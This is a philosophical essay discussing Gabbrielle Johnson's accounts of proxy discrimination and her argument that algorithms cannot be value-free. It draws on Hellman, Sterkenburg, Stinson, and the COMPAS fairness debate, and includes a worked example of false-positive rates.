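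Johnson may have a partial answer. She says in her 2024 abstract that an algorithm can also represent the protected feature itself, and that its use of proxies is then ordinary discrimination. An insurer's program might fit this description if it combined the Facebook group with other clues and formed an internal state that tracked the disease. A program that added a fixed amount to every group member's premium would not, yet its decisions seem just as objectionable.

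The condition does not require the proxy to correlate with the protected class today. Suppose a bank still avoids certain streets because someone listed them decades ago to exclude Black borrowers, but the residents of those streets are now no more likely to be Black than people elsewhere in the city. The list would still be a proxy for race, although it no longer harms Black borrowers more than others. That makes more sense if the aim is to explain why those streets are on the list than if it is to protect people from discrimination now. The condition may also be too broad, because discrimination helps to explain who has savings, a degree or good health. Even a bank that looked only at income could be using a proxy for race.

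Johnson accepts at least one consequence of this sort. In "Varieties of Bias" she adds a fourth evaluator of Mary's application, Dr. R, who considers only test scores and avoids any information about gender. Johnson thinks one could argue that Dr. R's method has a gender bias if unequal access to test preparation explains why women score lower, and so why the method excludes them. This is hard to reconcile with her more lenient view of Mark, who might be picking papers by citation count. If history can make test scores be about gender, it should be able to do the same for citation counts.

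### Hellman's objection

Hellman doubts that more examples will settle which account is right. People use "proxy" for all three relationships, and she sees no way to choose among them as descriptions of what a proxy is. In her view, someone who asks whether the Facebook group is a proxy is asking whether the insurer's use of it should count, legally or morally, as use of genetic information. Calling a feature a proxy in this sense means demanding the same strong justification for using it as for using the protected trait, though using it may still be permissible.

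Hellman also criticises Johnson's method. Johnson sets out to describe when a feature is about a protected class, but she treats the feeling that a case is "morally dubious" as evidence that the feature is about that class, though she calls this a fallible heuristic. Hellman replies that the feeling may instead reflect whether people think the law should treat the feature like the protected trait. The Facebook case strengthens this reply because it feels dubious too. By Johnson's heuristic, membership should have a robust connection to the protected class, but it doesn't meet her condition for one.

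Hellman argues that what counts as a proxy depends on the purpose of the practice in which the question comes up. She compares proxies in discrimination with proxies in voting. If Sarah can't attend a club meeting and signs a form that lets Paul vote for her, Paul is her proxy whether or not their opinions correlate. If the club's president could pick Sarah's stand-in and Sarah had no say in how that person voted, the stand-in might be called her proxy under the rules, but it would be wrong, given what voting is, to treat the vote as hers. Likewise, Hellman argues, a theory of proxies in discrimination depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits.

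The two test cases fit this well. Prince and Schwarcz discuss several aims of anti-discrimination laws, including reversing the effects of past discrimination and not deterring people from socially valuable behaviour. If the law protects race for the first reason, history matters and Johnson's treatment of zip codes looks right. History doesn't matter if the law protects genetic information for the second reason. An insurer that penalises people for joining a support group gives them a reason not to join, so the group should count as a proxy.

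The choice has practical consequences in university admissions, where the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in 2023. Some universities might now prefer applicants whose parents did not go to college, partly to admit more students from underrepresented minorities. A July 2025 memorandum from the US attorney general treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if they are intended to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics. On Johnson's account, the preference could be a proxy for race even without that intention, if past discrimination explains why fewer minority parents went to college. But her account is descriptive, so this alone wouldn't make the preference wrong. A court would still need the kind of theory Hellman asks for. Johnson's account could still help explain why a program rejects the people it does.

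### How far people and programs are alike

Johnson presents her comparison of human and algorithmic bias as a starting point and names three possible limits to it. The states involved may be about different things in people and in programs, even when the inputs and outputs look the same. People may deserve blame for their biases in a way that programs can't. Human biases may consist partly of feelings, which programs might be unable to have. She leaves all three questions open but thinks the comparison is worth making because methods for understanding bias in one domain may work in the other.

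Johnson and Gabe Dupre take the differences more seriously in their chapter "Uncanny Performance, Divergent Competence". According to her curriculum vitae, they presented it in Oslo in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release. As she describes the argument in "Varieties of Bias", a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend and a human judge may both call the same person a "recidivism risk", but nothing guarantees that they reached that conclusion by the same kind of reasoning. This surface agreement can lead to serious misunderstandings. For example, a judge might take the program's label as a finding about the defendant's character, when the program has only found that the defendant's record resembles those of people the police later rearrested.

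## Whether algorithms can be free of values

A judge may also trust a program's label because it does not seem to come from a person. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 40% of respondents thought that programs could make decisions free of human bias. Johnson (2023) argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that even a perfect engineer could not build such a program.

Johnson asks whether an engineer immune to pressures such as the need to make a profit could, even in principle, build a program whose way of drawing conclusions did not depend on any social or ethical values. She sets aside the obvious points that real engineers face such pressures and that data about people carry traces of how society has treated them. She limits the question to programs that use real data and affect real people, so a toy program that sorts made-up numbers would not be a counterexample.

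Johnson's 2020 article traced algorithmic bias to social patterns in data. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, objected that it "considers only biased datasets, not bias in algorithms themselves". Johnson's later article extends her conclusions from the data to the design of the algorithms. Stinson wrote the objection before that article came out, but the paper went online only in May 2025, when it no longer described Johnson's position.

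### Why the facts are not enough

Louise Antony calls the popular view that objectivity means relying only on facts "Dragnet objectivity", after a television detective who wanted "just the facts". Johnson argues that no detective, scientist or program could work this way, because of underdetermination: the same facts are compatible with more than one conclusion. Assuming that the future will be like the past doesn't solve the problem, since a new defendant may resemble some past defendants in age and others in type of offence, and something other than the facts has to settle which resemblance matters.

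Johnson calls whatever settles it a canon of inference, a term she takes from the philosopher of science Heather Douglas. Elsewhere she calls canons "biases", and one example is the visual system's assumption about light. She avoids that word here to stay out of a debate about whether biases are bad. In machine learning, engineers adopt canons when they choose, for instance, what type of model to fit to the data.

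In 1977 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the virtues of a good theory. Philosophers came to call these epistemic values, because they seem to help people find the truth. The value-free ideal permits them as canons of inference and excludes social, ethical and political values. It applies only to the inference itself, so a scientist may study malaria out of compassion, and a company may build a program for money, as long as neither motive affects what they take the evidence to show. On this view a program is value-free if its engineers could settle every design choice using Kuhn's list.

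### Can anyone separate the two kinds of values?

Johnson takes her argument against demarcation from Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science who drew up a rival to Kuhn's list of virtues. One of Longino's virtues is novelty, which requires a new theory to differ from accepted ones and so conflicts with Kuhn's requirement that it be consistent with them. Longino thinks either can be appropriate. But she argues that where accepted theories have helped to keep women down, people who insist on consistency are in effect accepting that situation, and people who prefer novelty are trying to change it.

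Johnson finds two arguments here. In the justification argument, social values enter when someone chooses between the lists. If the reason for preferring consistency to novelty is partly political, the choice is partly political too, even though consistency sounds purely epistemic. She thinks the reply that Kuhn's virtues are better guides to the truth either assumes what is in dispute or needs a further justification, which would itself need justifying, and so on without end.

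The most detailed reply to Johnson is by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who points out in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, that the regress threatens every kind of justification. David Hume asked why past cases should be any guide to new ones, and if no epistemic reason can finally answer him, no social value can either. So the lack of a final epistemic reason doesn't show that a social value took its place. Johnson suggests in a note that people have to stop justifying somewhere, and that where to stop is a pragmatic decision. That may be true, but a pragmatic decision isn't necessarily a political one, since an engineer might stop because of a deadline.

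Johnson prefers the constitutive argument, which concerns the nature of the values. Her example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. As she tells it, researchers treated the male body as the standard for the sake of simplicity. Twenty years later it emerged that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have, and that many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. She argues that in a society that treats men as the normal case, a preference for simplicity takes on that society's values.

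Other researchers dispute the facts. Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues (2023), in *Making a 'sex-difference fact'*, trace the lower dose for women to the approval of another product with the same active ingredient. The Food and Drug Administration had rejected that product twice over worries about driving. The manufacturer then proposed a half dose for women, which satisfied the agency without a new trial. Women had cleared the drug significantly more slowly than men in three of five studies, but in none after adjustment for body weight. *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019) put the difference at 35% and found that weight did not explain it. However, it found no evidence of impaired driving in either sex eight hours after a standard dose. In *Advancing evidence-based regulation*, the Organization for the Study of Sex Differences and the Society for Women's Health Research still treat the lower dose as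 well founded. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the case mainly shows regulators deciding, under uncertainty, which mistake would be worse.

Even in Johnson's account, the simple assumption did harm because it was false for half the patients, and an ordinary concern for accuracy could have exposed it. A defender of the value-free ideal can therefore say that the researchers applied epistemic values badly.

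Stinson has an example that avoids this problem. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose names began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait an extra two weeks for their classes to start. The same rule does no harm when it sorts students into equally good exam halls. So choosing a simple rule for a particular task can be unfair, and the rule's simplicity doesn't excuse the choice. But it doesn't follow that simplicity is itself a social value. To criticise the school boards for using a simple but unfair rule, we have to be able to distinguish its simplicity from its unfairness.

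Simplicity can also have a purely epistemic purpose. Sterkenburg cites a result from learning theory about programs that pick the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the engineer limits the program to a simple enough class of rules, and gives it enough cases drawn at random from the same source as the future ones, it will very probably pick a rule nearly as accurate as the best in the class. This guarantee about accuracy depends on simplicity, but it is modest. Even the best rule in the class may be poor, and modern neural networks often predict well with classes much too complex for the guarantee to apply.

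Sterkenburg's main example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. They based its structure on facts about images, such as the fact that a shape detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts. They made other choices for convenience. For example, the training method required a smoother measure of error than the number of mistakes, so they trained the network to minimize a substitute. Sterkenburg agrees with Johnson that engineers can't avoid choices that are not purely epistemic, but he concludes that epistemic reasons remain real reasons alongside the others. He leaves open whether convenience belongs with ethical and social values. If it doesn't, his conclusion is weaker than hers, because the zip-code reader's design might then contain no ethical or social values.

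Johnson's better example is the loss function, the formula that measures how bad each wrong prediction is. Suppose a program flags defendants who are likely to reoffend. If a false alarm counts as exactly as bad as a missed reoffender, the program minimises its expected loss by flagging everyone whose probability of reoffending is above 50%. If a false alarm counts as four times as bad, the cutoff rises to 80%. The right ratio can't be determined from the data, and treating the errors as equal is also a choice.

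Sterkenburg prefers to see the loss function as part of the problem the engineer sets before learning begins, though he admits that this boundary is hard to maintain in practice. Even if the boundary holds, the value judgment still affects whom the finished program flags.

### Inductive risk and COMPAS

Choosing a loss function is one way of dealing with inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence for a hypothesis is never complete, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

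Johnson applies this to a program that detects people in images. An accuracy of 75% would be inconvenient but acceptable if the program switches on the lights in an office, but it should be nearly perfect if the program helps a self-driving car avoid pedestrians. The images and the learning method could be the same in both cases, so the difference in standards must come from what happens when the program is wrong. Douglas adds that scientists must consider how others will act on their authority. Johnson thinks this applies at least as much to programs, which may judge far more people than any one scientist could.

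This argument is harder to reject than the one against demarcation, because it works even if epistemic and ethical values are perfectly distinct. Sterkenburg does not try to refute it and notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument of this type.

Her main case is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 of its scores and found that it had wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Other analysts replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested. Both findings can be true. Suppose, for example, that in each of two groups a program flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of its flags are correct.

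| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 75 | 30 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 300 of 375 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (false-positive rate) | 75 of 500 (15%) | 30 of 800 (3.75%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A. The program could equalize these rates by wrongly flagging 120 people in group B instead of 30. Then only half of its flags in group B would be correct, and judges would have reason to take those flags less seriously.

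Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that gaps like those ProPublica found are a direct consequence of using an equally reliable tool on groups with different reoffending rates. In the COMPAS data the rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. The 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* gives the relationship as a formula:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

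Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. In the example, PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), which is 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities. They considered three conditions. A score of 30% should mean that 30% of the people with that score reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who don't. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if it can predict perfectly. Johnson says the conditions can never hold together. This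 leaves out the two exceptions, but neither is likely in a real court. She rightly adds that the result applies to human judges too.

Johnson reads both sides of the COMPAS dispute as arguing from inductive risk. Critics say that wrongly flagging black defendants, whom the American justice system already treats worse, does so much harm that flagging them should require more confidence. Defenders say that judges without such tools would probably be more biased. Johnson doesn't decide between them, but argues that they are disagreeing about harm and fairness, which Kuhn's list can't settle.

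The theorem supports that point, but it has little to do with underdetermination. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conflict remains even if the tool already has the exact probability of reoffending for every type of defendant, so more data would not remove it. COMPAS is therefore good evidence for the argument from inductive risk, but much weaker evidence that engineers need social values to get from data to predictions.

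### Leaving the decision to someone else

The best defence of the value-free ideal concedes that accepting a conclusion requires a value judgment, but holds that scientists don't need to accept conclusions. Philosophers usually credit Richard Jeffrey (1956) with proposing that scientists only assign probabilities, though Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey saw great difficulties in the idea. COMPAS seems to fit the proposal. In its guide for practitioners, the developer limits the score to an initial assessment and leaves interpretation and planning to the practitioners. A judge could use the same score to refuse bail or to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble.

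Rudner had already answered that anyone who gives a probability of 70% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, which may also be wrong. Defenders reply that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. Their opponents say this is true only of ideal reasoners, whose confidence follows from the evidence by the rules of probability, and not of real scientists. Johnson concedes that programs might come closer to the ideal than scientists do.

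Johnson's main reply is that even so, few programs would qualify as value-free, because most classify people and things instead of just reporting probabilities. A self-driving car, for example, has to act on a 60% chance of a pedestrian, not only report it. She also cites evidence that risk scores influence judges, often in ways that widen sentencing disparities between groups.

This is convincing about the programs people use, but Johnson asked whether algorithms can be value-free *in principle*. If a program that only estimates probabilities could be value-free, the answer is partly yes. To avoid that answer, she needs either Rudner's reply, which she does not insist on, or the argument against demarcation, which she says still applies to how the program arrives at its probabilities. Her most general conclusion therefore depends on the weaker of her two arguments.

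### Should engineers still try?

Johnson then argues that if algorithms can't be value-free, it is false that they ought to be, since "ought" implies "can". In *Sisyphean science* (2023), Menon and Stegenga reject this step for science. They say that the principle applies to actions, and that an unattainable state of affairs, such as world peace, may still be worth pursuing. A common definition of the value-free ideal also requires only that scientists "strive to minimize" the influence of such values, so showing that some influence will always remain does not refute the ideal. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes this definition, though it goes on to reject the ideal.

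Menon and Stegenga suggest finding and reducing the cases where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. Scientists can collect more evidence until it satisfies both cautious and bold people, or report a probability and let others decide. Both methods have drawbacks, since evidence takes time and money and a heavily hedged conclusion may be useless. The advice seems sensible for the person-detector, which might become accurate enough for both the office and the car. It is less helpful for COMPAS, where better predictions could narrow the gap in false-positive rates but would close it only if they were perfect.

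The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because Menon and Stegenga also think that scientists should not pretend that they are already free of values. Johnson likewise wants engineers to make their value judgments openly. She discusses a method that James Johndrow and Kristian Lum published in 2019, which gives black and white defendants the same distribution of predicted risk. They chose this goal because nobody has data on who commits crimes, only on outcomes such as rearrest, which reflect bias against black people. They left "policymakers and ethicists" to judge the choice.

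Johnson approves of giving ethics an explicit place in the design, but she doubts that predictions should always be equal across groups. Women commit fewer crimes than men, for example, so equal predictions would probably be a mistake. Everyone also belongs to several groups at once. In the invented example, flagging as many people in group B as in group A would mean flagging 375 people in group B when only 200 reoffend, so at least 175 of the flags would be wrong. That looks unfair if the reoffending rates are accurate, but much less so if the police catch fewer of group B's offenders.

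Johnson thinks no general formula can settle such cases, so she calls for an Ethical Review Board for machine learning, modeled on the institutional review boards that oversee the ethics of scientific research. Campaign groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League already do valuable work, she says, but they lack the authority to make companies comply.

Johnson doesn't say which programs a board would review or who would appoint its members. The appointments matter because one argument for the value-free ideal, which Menon and Stegenga describe, is that public policy should reflect the values of citizens and not those of a few experts. Johnson wants people who know moral philosophy, critical race theory and gender studies to assess algorithms, and they would also be a small group of experts. A board would be easier to defend if it had to publish the value judgments it approved, so that elected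 officials could overrule them.
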